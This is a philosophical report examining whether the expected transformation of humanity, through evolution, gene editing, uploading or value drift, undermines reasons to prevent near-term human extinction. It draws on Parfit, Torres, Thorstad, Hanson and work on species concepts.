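# If humanity will change beyond recognition, is there any point in preventing its extinction?

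## What is the objection, and what does it assume?

Most people who discuss human extinction assume that preventing it would be worthwhile, and philosophers have offered several reasons why. One objection to all of these reasons starts from the premise that humans will change. Species evolve, technology may alter bodies and minds faster than evolution does, and in the far future there may be nobody whom a person alive now would recognise as human. According to the objection, if people of the present kind are going to disappear anyway, it matters little whether they disappear soon.

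The debate around this question is recent. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, explains that until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West believed humans could die out. Educated people saw nature as a "Great Chain of Being", a complete series of creatures from which none could disappear, and Christians believed God's plan ruled out the disappearance of humanity. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the idea of the chain in the early 1800s, but according to Torres, philosophers began to explore the full range of positions on extinction only around 2015.

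Much of the case for prevention goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the war without survivors also prevents all later generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that loss at 500 trillion people, if humanity would otherwise last another ten million years. The objection begins with a doubt about who those people would be.

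In one possible future, a catastrophe kills everyone this century. In another, nobody dies early and people keep raising children as before, but their descendants change so much that in a million years no being like present humans exists. Contributors to a message-board thread, *Would you rather our species went extinct, or evolved beyond recognition?*, debated nearly this choice. One of them preferred even unintelligent descendants to none, partly because intelligence might evolve again.

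A million years from now, there would be nobody like us whether humanity had died in a catastrophe or slowly changed. But after the slow change there would still be descendants, however strange, and a million years of lives before them, many recognisably human. Anyone who thinks the prospect of slow change makes the catastrophe no great loss has to discount both those descendants and the lives that came before them.

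In this report, a pessimist is someone who holds that coming transformation leaves little reason to prevent near-term extinction. Transformation means a change in bodies, minds or values so large that the resulting beings would not count as humans of the present kind. Near-term extinction means that all humans die within the next few centuries and leave no descendants or successors. An optimist thinks prevention is worthwhile even if our descendants turn out very different. The labels don't describe how well someone expects the future to go, so a pessimist can enjoy life and expect the far future to go splendidly for whoever lives in it, while an optimist can have grave doubts about it.

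### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the pessimist's reasoning has three premises.

1. Beings like present humans will cease to exist in the long run even without a catastrophe.
2. What makes preventing extinction worthwhile is the persistence of such beings.
3. Delaying a certain loss is worth little.

Therefore, there is little reason to prevent near-term extinction.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If (1) were false, and people much like those alive today could last indefinitely, preventing a catastrophe would secure something permanent rather than merely delay a loss. If (2) were false because descendants matter even when they are strange, the passing of the present human type may matter little, but a catastrophe that left no descendants would matter a great deal. The slow change would then be no reason to be indifferent to the catastrophe. Without (3), a pessimist could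 still believe that humans of the present kind will disappear and that only they count, but would have to put some value on the many thousands of years for which such people might otherwise have continued to exist.

For the argument to work, (2) must mean that the persistence of beings like present humans is the *only* thing, or very nearly the only thing, that makes preventing extinction worthwhile. If it is one good among several, the rest of the argument does not count against the others. The meaning of (2) also depends on who belongs among "such beings", and there is no fixed usage in the literature. Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use that word in many ways without clear agreement on what it means.

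There is also a tension between (2) and (3). "Persistence" could mean lasting for ever or lasting for a long time. If it means lasting for ever, (3) follows almost immediately, since no finite delay brings anyone nearer to for ever. But it is odd to make everything depend on lasting for ever, since few people think a city or a language is pointless because it will not be eternal. If persistence means lasting for a long time, (2) is much easier to believe, but then anyone who accepts it should want delay. A pessimist who takes this reading needs a separate argument for (3).

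Premise (1) can also be supported without appealing to transformation. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues from cosmology that the stars will eventually go out and too little energy will remain for living things, so the alternative to extinction soon "is simply extinction at a later time". This makes the end of both humanity and its altered descendants about as sure as anything in science. A pessimist who relies on this argument no longer needs (2), or any claim about transformation, and the case then depends entirely on the claim that delay is worth little. Handfield does not accept that claim without qualification. He argues that putting off the end benefits the generation that would otherwise be last, although he quotes the philosopher James Lenman's view that, impersonally considered, the date makes "no very obvious difference".

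### A version from the blogs

The argument has no standard statement. Handfield describes, but does not adopt, the attitude of someone who shrugs off extinction "as nothing special". Storms and famines give such a person reasons to act, and the fact that the species may end adds nothing to those reasons. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a New Atlantis review of a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, reports a related idea from Kirsch, who finds the point that humans will someday go extinct "hard to refute" when so much scientific and religious belief already treats humanity's present form as a phase.

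A fuller version appears in *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, an undated essay on the blog The Philosopher's Beard. The essay begins with Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who taught that death is nothing to fear because nobody is around to experience being dead. The essayist thinks people who say they fear death really fear the process of dying, or worry about what will happen to their families and unfinished projects. The essay argues that the species has even less at stake than a person. It is "merely a taxonomic unit", a set into which biologists sort creatures of similar and compatible physiology when that is useful. It has no life projects and no mind, so it can have no interest in its own survival.

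The essayist thinks extinction seems so dreadful because of disaster films, which can only show the killing. To separate the absence of humans from the killing of humans, the essayist considers gentler endings. Over thousands or millions of years, people might evolve into some other form, upload themselves (move their minds onto computers), or otherwise become creatures that no biologist would classify as *Homo sapiens*. According to the essayist, anyone who cannot see why it should matter whether creatures physiologically compatible with present humans still exist in millions of years has already understood the point.

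The essayist also considers the rejoinder that a universe with humans seems to contain more value than one without them, because humans value things such as the beauty of Saturn's rings. The essayist answers that other living things have interests too, even plants, to which sunlight matters. The essayist adds that humanity's post-human forms would still value things, and that if they did not, nobody would be left to notice the difference.

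The essay is fairly persuasive as an argument against caring about a biological category, but it supports the pessimist less than its title suggests. The essayist recommends indifference to the species but discusses no policy, and grants that people care about their children's future and about institutions such as countries, all of which "would necessarily also end" if there were no more humans. Those concerns are already a reason to prevent a catastrophe. The gentle endings persuade the reader because children are still born and institutions can go on changing, whereas a war that kills everyone stops both. The essay doesn't support premise (2) either. If membership of *Homo sapiens* has no importance, then a future of altered descendants has lost nothing important, and an optimist can fully accept the point about taxonomy.

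The appeal to Epicurus is weaker still. Handfield denies that an event can harm nobody just because nobody will experience it. On Handfield's view, a death is bad for someone when living on would have brought enough good, even if the person isn't there to feel deprived. The essayist could reply that a species, unlike a person, has no welfare to lose. That seems right, but it rules out only harm to the species. It leaves open whether it is a loss if later people, or beings of some other kind, never get to live.

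### Which extinction?

Part of the trouble is that "extinction" can refer to several different events. The philosopher Émile Torres counts at least six types. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) defines the three that matter most for this argument. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if humans have successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

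In one case Torres considers, genetic engineers might produce a new species of posthumans (beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities well outside the present human range), after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. In another, humans might build intelligent machines that feel nothing, then dwindle away and leave the machines behind. The table lists these cases alongside the plain catastrophe.

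| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills everyone and nothing succeeds humanity | Yes | Yes | No, since there are no successors |
| Posthumans arise and the last *Homo sapiens* die out | Yes | No | Only if the posthumans lack something essential |
| Machines without consciousness take humanity's place | Yes | No | Yes, for anyone who thinks consciousness essential |

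Torres has not always used the terms this way. In the comments on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post announcing a survey of philosophers, Torres defined *terminal* extinction as requiring that humanity leave no successors, and used "phyletic extinction" for when *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. The later definitions are more useful for stating the pessimist's argument because they distinguish the end of the species from the end of its lineage.

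According to premise (1), terminal extinction is coming in any case. Optimists disagree with premise (2), that extinction is bad because it is terminal. They think it is bad mostly because it is final, and the catastrophe would cause final extinction, while the slow change would not. Many of the writers who worry most about extinction agree with the optimists. Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, expects that fulfilling humanity's potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity, and he sees that transformation as part of the reason to survive.

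Torres introduced these terms to warn about such people. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres argues that when transhumanists (who want to remake human nature by technology) and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) say they oppose human extinction, they mean only the final kind. Some of them would welcome the replacement of *Homo sapiens*. Others would not mind it once posthumans exist, an attitude Torres calls "extinction neutralism". Torres, by contrast, values the existing species and wants it to survive and flourish. This position shows that strong attachment to *Homo sapiens* need not lead to the pessimist's resignation. Someone who has that attachment and doubts that transformation is unavoidable will want both to prevent the catastrophe and to resist the replacement.

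### Dying out and being gone

Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process in which the last people die, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Two people may agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad, but for different reasons. One is thinking of the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of the people who would never exist, and may consider their absence by far the worst part.

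The pessimist's argument applies only to Being Extinct. A woman who dies in a pandemic at thirty loses the same decades whatever her remote descendants would have looked like, so her death is no less bad. The conclusion is therefore narrower than its wording suggests. At most, the argument shows that we have little reason to prevent near-term extinction *beyond* our reasons to prevent any disaster that kills as many people. Preventing that many deaths would still justify a great deal of work against engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

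The argument threatens the extra weight that followers of Parfit give to extinction. Torres points out that someone who regards Being Extinct as a great evil in itself has grounds to favour work on extinction-level threats over work on smaller catastrophes, even if that means doing less to treat disease in poor countries. If the pessimist is right, much of the case for that priority is lost. A purer test is an extinction with no victims, in which everyone alive freely decides against having children and lives out a full and comfortable life. The optimist thinks something of great value would still be lost, while the pessimist thinks it would have been lost even without extinction.

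One kind of harm is hard to assign to either the process of extinction or its aftermath. Handfield agrees that we have reason to spare a last generation the famine and war it might endure, whether or not the species continues. But he thinks its members would suffer another loss, because many of their projects need later people to carry them on, and he considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species. Living people would suffer this loss, but its cause would be the absence of anyone after them. The later people need not belong to the same species, since Handfield says in a footnote that cultural continuity between present and future achievements is what counts, and this directly challenges premise (2).

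### Two objections that sound similar

Some people oppose preventing extinction because they think life is bad. The philosopher David Benatar defends antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong because of the harms that await any child. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post, explains that both views can imply that whoever prevents extinction shares responsibility for the suffering of everyone born afterwards. Torres describes a fringe movement, the efilists (from "life" spelled backwards), who would end all sentient life if they could. Benatar and most other antinatalists reject violence and rely on persuasion.

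The pessimist in this argument is easily confused with the philosophical pessimist, who holds that life in general is not worth living. They disagree about whether it would be good if people much like those alive today, with lives about as good, could go on for ever. An antinatalist would think it bad, whereas the pessimist about transformation would welcome it and regrets only that it cannot happen.

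Another argument against prevention is that catastrophe is so likely, sooner or later, that averting it once achieves little. David Thorstad develops this argument rigorously in *High risk, low reward*. He defines "existential risk pessimism" as the claim that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is very high, say 20 per cent, and shows that it can undercut the case for reducing the risk. An existential catastrophe either ends intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently wrecks its prospects.

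His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, treats every such catastrophe as extinction and gives each century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At an extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. At 0.1 per cent, it is nearly a thousand times. Let *r* be the risk per century and *v* the value of one century. If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected value of the rest. The policy is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk from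 20 per cent to 10 is worth half the value of one century, and so is halving it from 2 per cent to 1. A policy that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the more dangerous the world is.

The figures improve greatly if humanity is in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety, because surviving those centuries could then lead to a very long future. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is poorly supported.

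Thorstad's argument, like the pessimist's, implies that preventing extinction secures less of a future than its defenders suppose. But his model doesn't require the people of later centuries to resemble present humans, and a century of posthuman life can be worth *v* or more. If the risk of catastrophe fell close to zero and stayed there, his argument would no longer apply, but the pessimist's still would, because a million perfectly safe years would give humans ample time to turn into something else.

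## How likely is it that humans will not stay as they are?

A mammal species usually lasts about a million years, according to *Q&A*, an overview of extinction research. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*, which draws on more than 3,000 fossil species, gives an average of about 2.3 million years for North American mammals of the past 66 million years. These figures reflect evolutionary change as well as extinction, because palaeontologists generally recognise a new species when a new distinguishing feature appears in the fossils. The average duration is therefore also a very rough guide to how long a lineage takes to evolve such a feature.

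The pessimist can cite this record in support of premise (1), that beings like present humans will disappear even without a catastrophe. Our closest relatives lasted for somewhat shorter periods. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports a median span of 620,000 years for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), or 970,000 after correcting for bias in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* is more than 300,000 years old. If species end at a constant rate, which fits the fossils fairly well, a species with a median span of 620,000 years has about an 11 per cent chance of ending in any given 100,000 years, and about a 0.1 per cent chance in any given millennium, however old it already is.

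*Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much bodies change over such periods. It describes jaws, teeth and vertebrae about 773,000 years old from a cave in Casablanca. One adult jaw is long and low and slopes back at the front, as in the older species *Homo erectus*, while some of the teeth are closer to those of later humans. Genetic evidence puts the last common ancestor of present-day people and Neanderthals at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago, which was long enough for one population to produce two distinct kinds of human.

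Natural selection continued after people began farming and living in cities. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for gene variants whose frequency rose or fell more consistently than migration and chance could explain, and found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years. Selection also changed direction on a variant that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis, which rose from about zero to 9 per cent, then fell back to 3 per cent over the last 3,000 years. But we would still recognise a farmer of ten thousand years ago as human. At this pace, a change large enough to matter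 to the pessimist would probably take hundreds of thousands of years.

Humans may well survive natural disasters for that long. At a constant yearly risk *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cautiously set *t*, the time humans have existed so far, at 200,000 years. If the yearly risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had been above 1 in 87,000, humans would have had less than a one in ten chance of lasting that long. If the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* is the better guide, the same reasoning puts the risk below 1 in 870,000. Neither bound applies to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which earlier humans never faced.

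### Faster than genes

Culture changes faster than bodies. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 measured rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of spear points and the thickness of pots, with 503 in animal bodies. Change looks faster over short periods, partly because ups and downs cancel out over long ones, so Perreault compared the two over equal intervals. In one year a typical artefact measurement changed by 2.2 per cent and a typical animal measurement by 1.4 per cent. Over a thousand years the figures were 42 and 6 per cent.

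Pots are poor evidence of what people care about. Surveys measure values directly, though only over a few decades. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Differences between countries in the acceptance of homosexuality more than doubled. On the values that diverged most, Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards tolerance and self-expression, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

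Values can shift a long way within a lifetime, but they don't all shift together. Today's values would vanish only if every society abandoned them. The surveys cover divorce, religion and authority, where disagreement is common. They offer much less evidence that people might stop caring about friendship or relief from pain.

### From edited embryos to a new species

Gene editing could change bodies faster than natural selection does. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, explains how it might eventually produce a new species. Germline edits pass from parents to children and would accumulate over many generations. Some could be radical, such as genes taken from other animals to give people physical abilities that no human has now. The edited genome would grow more distant from the ordinary human one, until edited and unedited people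 could no longer have viable offspring together. Biologists often treat such a reproductive barrier as the dividing line between species.

Rueda concludes that a posthuman species is biologically possible in the very long term, and treats whether to create one as a separate question. But a reproductive barrier would not form easily, because genes keep mixing as long as edited and unedited people have children together. Even if a barrier did form, a posthuman species living alongside *Homo sapiens* would not make premise (1) true. The unedited population would also have to disappear, either because everyone took up editing or because the people who refused it died out.

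Editing human embryos has barely started. Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* that in 2018 the scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. According to Akbari and colleagues, a natural gene variant that protects against HIV in people with two copies took about 4,000 years to rise from 2 to 8 per cent in West Eurasia. An editor can try to give an embryo similar protection in one step, but changing a population would require editing millions of them.

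Companies want to go further. Undark (2026) named three startups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics, which is testing a way to repair disease-causing genes (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Such repairs would mostly give children a version of a gene that healthy people already have. They would make human genomes more alike, so they are very different from the radical enhancements Rueda has in mind.

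Each round of editing also takes a generation, because children must grow up and have children before the next round can begin. At twenty years per generation, ten rounds would take two centuries. Producing a new species this way would take at least centuries, and probably millennia.

### Minds that can be copied

Uploading minds to computers would remove the wait between generations. Uploaded minds, or digital minds built from scratch, might be able to copy themselves and change quickly. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how competition could then favour digital minds that concentrated better, enjoyed their work more or were more afraid of doing it badly. These minds might win more of the work and make more copies of themselves. Traits that brought no advantage could disappear, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick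 Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete economically.

Once such minds existed, changes that take evolution a million years might take decades or less. This is the fastest route to transformation, but it has the least evidence behind it. Neither Rueda nor Assadi says when people will be able to copy a mind, and Assadi calls these scenarios "highly speculative". As with gene editing, some people might also choose to remain as they are.

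### How far could values drift?

In an online exchange about AI with the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, compared humans with their fish ancestors. Each generation was much like the one before and, if it could have spoken, might have said that its offspring shared its goals. Yet after hundreds of millions of years, their descendants care about worshipping Jesus and the prestige of nations. Tomasik expects successive generations of AI to diverge from us in the same way, perhaps more dramatically, because biology doesn't constrain them. He therefore doubts that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will prevent human extinction in the long run. Drift might be smaller if people developed ways to reduce it and cooperated to use them, but Tomasik is sceptical that they would cooperate.

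Miller agreed that beings alive in a million years may have little interest in today's human values. But he thought the fish story suffered from survivorship bias. Most mutations are harmful, most populations that try to spread into new habitats fail, and most new species, he said, die out within about a million years. We notice the lineages that lasted because we belong to one of them. Miller expects new kinds of mind to be fragile too. He would postpone radical changes until humans have settled other planets, and perhaps other stars, and have seen how much they can achieve without augmentation. Tomasik replied that intelligent beings can solve new problems by reasoning, without waiting to evolve a solution.

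Neither of them expects present human values to last forever. Miller argues that if most attempts at a successor fail, hurrying to replace humans could leave no descendants at all, which is a reason to delay transformation. Neither of them mentioned that fish still exist, which is a problem for the fish analogy. One branch of the family became human while others stayed in the water. Even the human branch kept some old concerns, such as finding food and mates and avoiding injury.

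In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that values would change enormously even without AI. He assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, people could soon, perhaps within their own lifetimes, have descendants with very different values.

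Anthropology and history give the first two assumptions considerable support. The third is a forecast, and the claim that drift will come soon depends on it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which Hanson went further and suggested that over time human values could change to any degree. Grace replied that many values are only means to an end, and that beneath them people have more stable ones, such as wanting to experience happiness. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters, and saw no principle for deciding. Someone might accept that a favourite song will be forgotten if people still like hip hop, or that hip hop will be forgotten if people still enjoy music.

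That difficulty is as much a problem for the pessimist as for Grace. Premise (1) is almost certainly true, and could come true within decades, if what matters is a love of some particular song. The history of changing customs is much weaker evidence for the premise if what matters is a capacity for enjoyment. According to Lantz, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. He expects values that serve a purpose to last as long as the purpose does, rather than change at random, which falls well short of predicting a complete loss.

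In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably end up with alien goals and create a future of little value. He thinks their reasoning implies the same about any descendants shaped by training or natural selection, including biological ones. He finds this conclusion absurd, partly because he expects joy and happiness to be common among minds. Hanson believes that values will change radically, but doesn't believe that everything good will be lost when they do.

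People also disagree about how different past people would find us. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told Hanson that an average ancient Greek would get over the initial shock and see much to like in the modern world. Hanson listed things the Greek might still hate, including the neglect of the old gods, family lineages and respect for elders. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror. Aristotle defended slavery, but might have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it. If so, he would have endorsed this change in his society's values on reflection, but a pessimist who counts every change in values as a loss would have to count the end of slavery as one.

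### Changes that nobody chose

People may not get to decide which changes happen. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The best historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Most would probably not have chosen this, but no group could have prevented it everywhere.

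This is the mechanism that was missing from the account of gene editing. If enhanced people or digital minds outcompeted everyone else, the old human type could disappear even though many people wanted to keep it. Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban changes that give a competitive advantage, states could coordinate without a common government, or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. Assadi then sets a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, on the assumption that one is certain if all three are absent:

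P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi offers no figures, but someone who puts each of the three probabilities at 50 per cent, for example, should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5 per cent likely. If each is put at only 10 per cent, that minimum falls to one in a thousand. These figures assume that humans don't go extinct first. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since Assadi points out that competition helped produce today's world, which contains many good things.

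### Could people stay much as they are?

People have sometimes held back a technology or agreed to give one up. Assadi mentions the successful campaign against CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, and the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. Heritable genome editing is a current test of such restraint. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, reports that the United States, much of Europe and many other countries ban it. ISCT (2025), a society for cell and gene therapy, joined two other organisations in calling for a ten-year global moratorium, partly because there is a lack of evidence that editing is safe and no global agreement about its ethics. But the pressure to proceed continues. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, supports a temporary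 moratorium because the science is advancing quickly, and points to new work at Columbia University on more precise editing of human embryos.

Isolation can also protect a way of life. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had no farmers to compete with until ships could reach them, and some of the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean still live by hunting and gathering. Assadi thinks the distances between communities in space might one day protect them in a similar way.

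Technology might allow people to stop their values from changing. If a group gave its goals to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people), the AI might enforce them indefinitely. It would not have to age, copies could preserve its instructions accurately, and engineers might be able to restore an earlier version if its goals began to drift. Much longer human lives could have a similar effect, because values often change when one generation replaces another. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson worries that humanity will coordinate globally to prevent change, stay in the solar system and slowly decay.

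Holding human values steady would not stop human bodies from changing, and no arrangement for preserving values is sure to last. Assadi notes that a world government could rule for a million years and still cover only a small part of the time for which Earth will support life. To keep humans as they are for that long, people would have to resist both new technologies and natural selection, perhaps by continually correcting their own genes. They might choose to do this, but the changes could resume after a single long lapse.

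The pessimist therefore has good reason to expect bodies and customs to change a great deal eventually, but the evidence does not show that this will happen soon. Natural selection would probably need hundreds of thousands of years, and anything much faster depends on technologies that people have not developed, or may decide not to use. There is even less evidence that everything we value will disappear. We can learn from fossils that a jaw changed shape, and from surveys that parents stopped prizing obedience, but we cannot learn from either whether people in a million years will still love their children.

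## Does a species or a culture end when it changes?

Some species in the fossil record may have disappeared without dying out. *Australopithecus anamensis*, an early relative of humans, lived in East Africa about four million years ago. Slightly later fossils from the same region belong to *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species that includes the skeleton Lucy. The jaws and teeth seem to change gradually, and many palaeontologists concluded that a single population had evolved from one species into the other. If they are right, each generation raised the next, and researchers just switch to a new name at some point in the series. Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears because its lineage has changed into another species. However, a 3.8-million-year-old skull has persuaded some researchers that the two species overlapped for at least 100,000 years. In that case, *afarensis*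 branched off and the remaining *anamensis* may really have died out.

Pseudoextinction suggests a reply to the pessimist. An optimist can accept premise (1), that beings like present humans will eventually disappear, but deny that humanity will have ended, because humanity can survive without staying the same. Whether this reply works depends on what makes a later population the same species as an earlier one, or a later culture the same as an earlier one.

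### Who could have children with whom

Biologists offer more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The best known, the biological species concept, separates species by barriers to interbreeding, which gene editing might one day create. The biologist Michael Ghiselin (2005) explains in *Taxonomy as the Organization of Knowledge* that two populations can exchange some genes and still be different species, provided the exchange is too small to merge them again or stop them from diverging further.

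The concept works fairly well for animals alive at the same time but badly across long periods, since a woman alive today and a man born in a million years will never meet. Asking whether they could have children if they did meet can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that people living 500,000 years from now could have children with people of today and with people living 500,000 years later still, but that the first and last groups could not have children together. The middle group would then belong to the same species as each of the other two, while those two would belong to different species. A biologist could draw a line somewhere for convenience, but the concept doesn't determine where.

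According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Hull argued that, in all but a few cases, one species turns into another so gradually that there is no principled place to draw a boundary between them.

### A species as a single long-lived thing

Ghiselin (1974), in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem*, and Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, proposed that biologists were wrong to treat a species as a class and that each species is an individual, a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a place in history. Gold is a class. Anything with atomic number 79 is gold, wherever and whenever it exists, even if it has no connection to any other gold. A species differs because it has no comparable test for membership. Mutation or chance can remove almost any trait from some of its members, and related species share many of the same traits.

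Ghiselin later compared *Homo sapiens* with Canada. Ontario is a part of Canada, not an example of "a Canada", and in the same way a person is a part of *Homo sapiens*. Descent makes someone a part of the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family: a boy's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be his brother.

Hull's main argument that species are connected lineages starts from natural selection. A rare trait can become common over many generations only if parents pass it to their offspring, so whatever evolves by selection must be a connected series of parents and children. Crane (2004), in *On the Metaphysics of Species*, found a gap in this reasoning. A car is a vehicle that can propel itself, and it needs fuel to do so, but not every car has fuel in it. Likewise, a species needs connected generations to evolve, but this doesn't prove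 that all its members must belong to one connected series.

If Ghiselin and Hull are right, a gradually altered humanity could still be *Homo sapiens*, just as Canada has gained provinces and rewritten laws without ceasing to be Canada. Hull held that no trait is essential to being human in the biological sense, not even reason, sociability or a moral sense, and that someone born without any of them is still human.

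But the view leaves open how much change an individual can survive. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* compares a species to the ship of Theseus, which had been completely rebuilt by the end of its voyage, and accepts that a species can change imperceptibly until it is no longer the individual it once was. So someone can agree with Ghiselin and Hull about what a species is and still agree with the pessimist that slow change will end ours.

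Crane describes a more sceptical position, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that, strictly speaking, no species persists through change. There is only a succession of classes that closely resemble one another, and talk of one species evolving is a loose way of describing the succession. This doesn't help the pessimist, because a class is defined by its members, and every birth and death therefore already replaces one class with another. If that kind of ending were a reason not to prevent extinction, it would apply however little humanity changed.

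### Ending only by splitting

The German biologist Willi Hennig proposed a rule that settles how much change a species can survive. A species begins when one lineage splits into two, and it ends when it splits again or dies out. Mark Ridley later developed a stricter version that ignores what the animals look like and whether they can interbreed. As Frozen Evolution's *Species cladistic* explains, a lineage remains one species under this rule until it branches, however much its members change.

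This view clearly supports the optimist. It implies that if all of humanity changed together and never split into separate lineages, people in a million years would still be *Homo sapiens*, even if they had gills. Pseudoextinction would be impossible, and by Torres's definition, terminal extinction would not have occurred either.

Hennig's rule is much less attractive when a species branches. Suppose a few thousand people settled on another planet and their descendants never again had children with anyone from Earth. Under Hennig's rule, *Homo sapiens* would end at the moment of separation and two new species would replace it, even if people on both planets stayed exactly as they are now and the only loss was their separation from distant relatives.

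Kornet and McAllister (2005), in *The Composite Species Concept*, picture all life as a network of lines running from parents to children. Lines separate constantly, since even siblings start separate branches, but most branches later rejoin when descendants have children together. A split becomes permanent once one of its branches dies out. They show that if every permanent split produced new species, a road accident that killed a couple and all their children would divide humankind into two new species, and many species would last less than a generation.

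Kornet and McAllister propose to count a permanent split only when it comes with the fixation of a new trait, which roughly means that everyone in one of the resulting groups has the trait. They also allow the parent species to survive when a new one branches off. The settlers would then remain *Homo sapiens* until a new trait became fixed among them, and the people on Earth could remain *Homo sapiens* afterwards. If humanity changed as a whole, it would probably pass through a series of species, because small permanent splits are so common that there would nearly always be one when a new trait became universal. The trait need not matter to anyone, so even a new earlobe shape might be enough.

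So the optimist's reply succeeds under Hennig's rule and probably fails under Kornet and McAllister's, while the interbreeding test gives no definite answer. Further work on fossils or genes would not resolve this, because people may agree on every fact about our altered descendants' ancestry and anatomy but use different rules to decide whether those descendants are still *Homo sapiens*. Biologists design such rules to describe evolution, not to determine what is worth saving.

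### How cultures stay alive

The reply is stronger for cultures, because many people have a stake in their culture's survival and have seen cultures survive while changing. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, starts from the fact that immigrants and their host country adapt to each other. He regards these changes as inevitable and thinks it is misdirected to try to stop them by preserving a particular culture. In his view, immigrants have no general right to resist the changes that a new society demands of them, and the host nation has no general right to impose restrictions on them to keep its national culture as it was.

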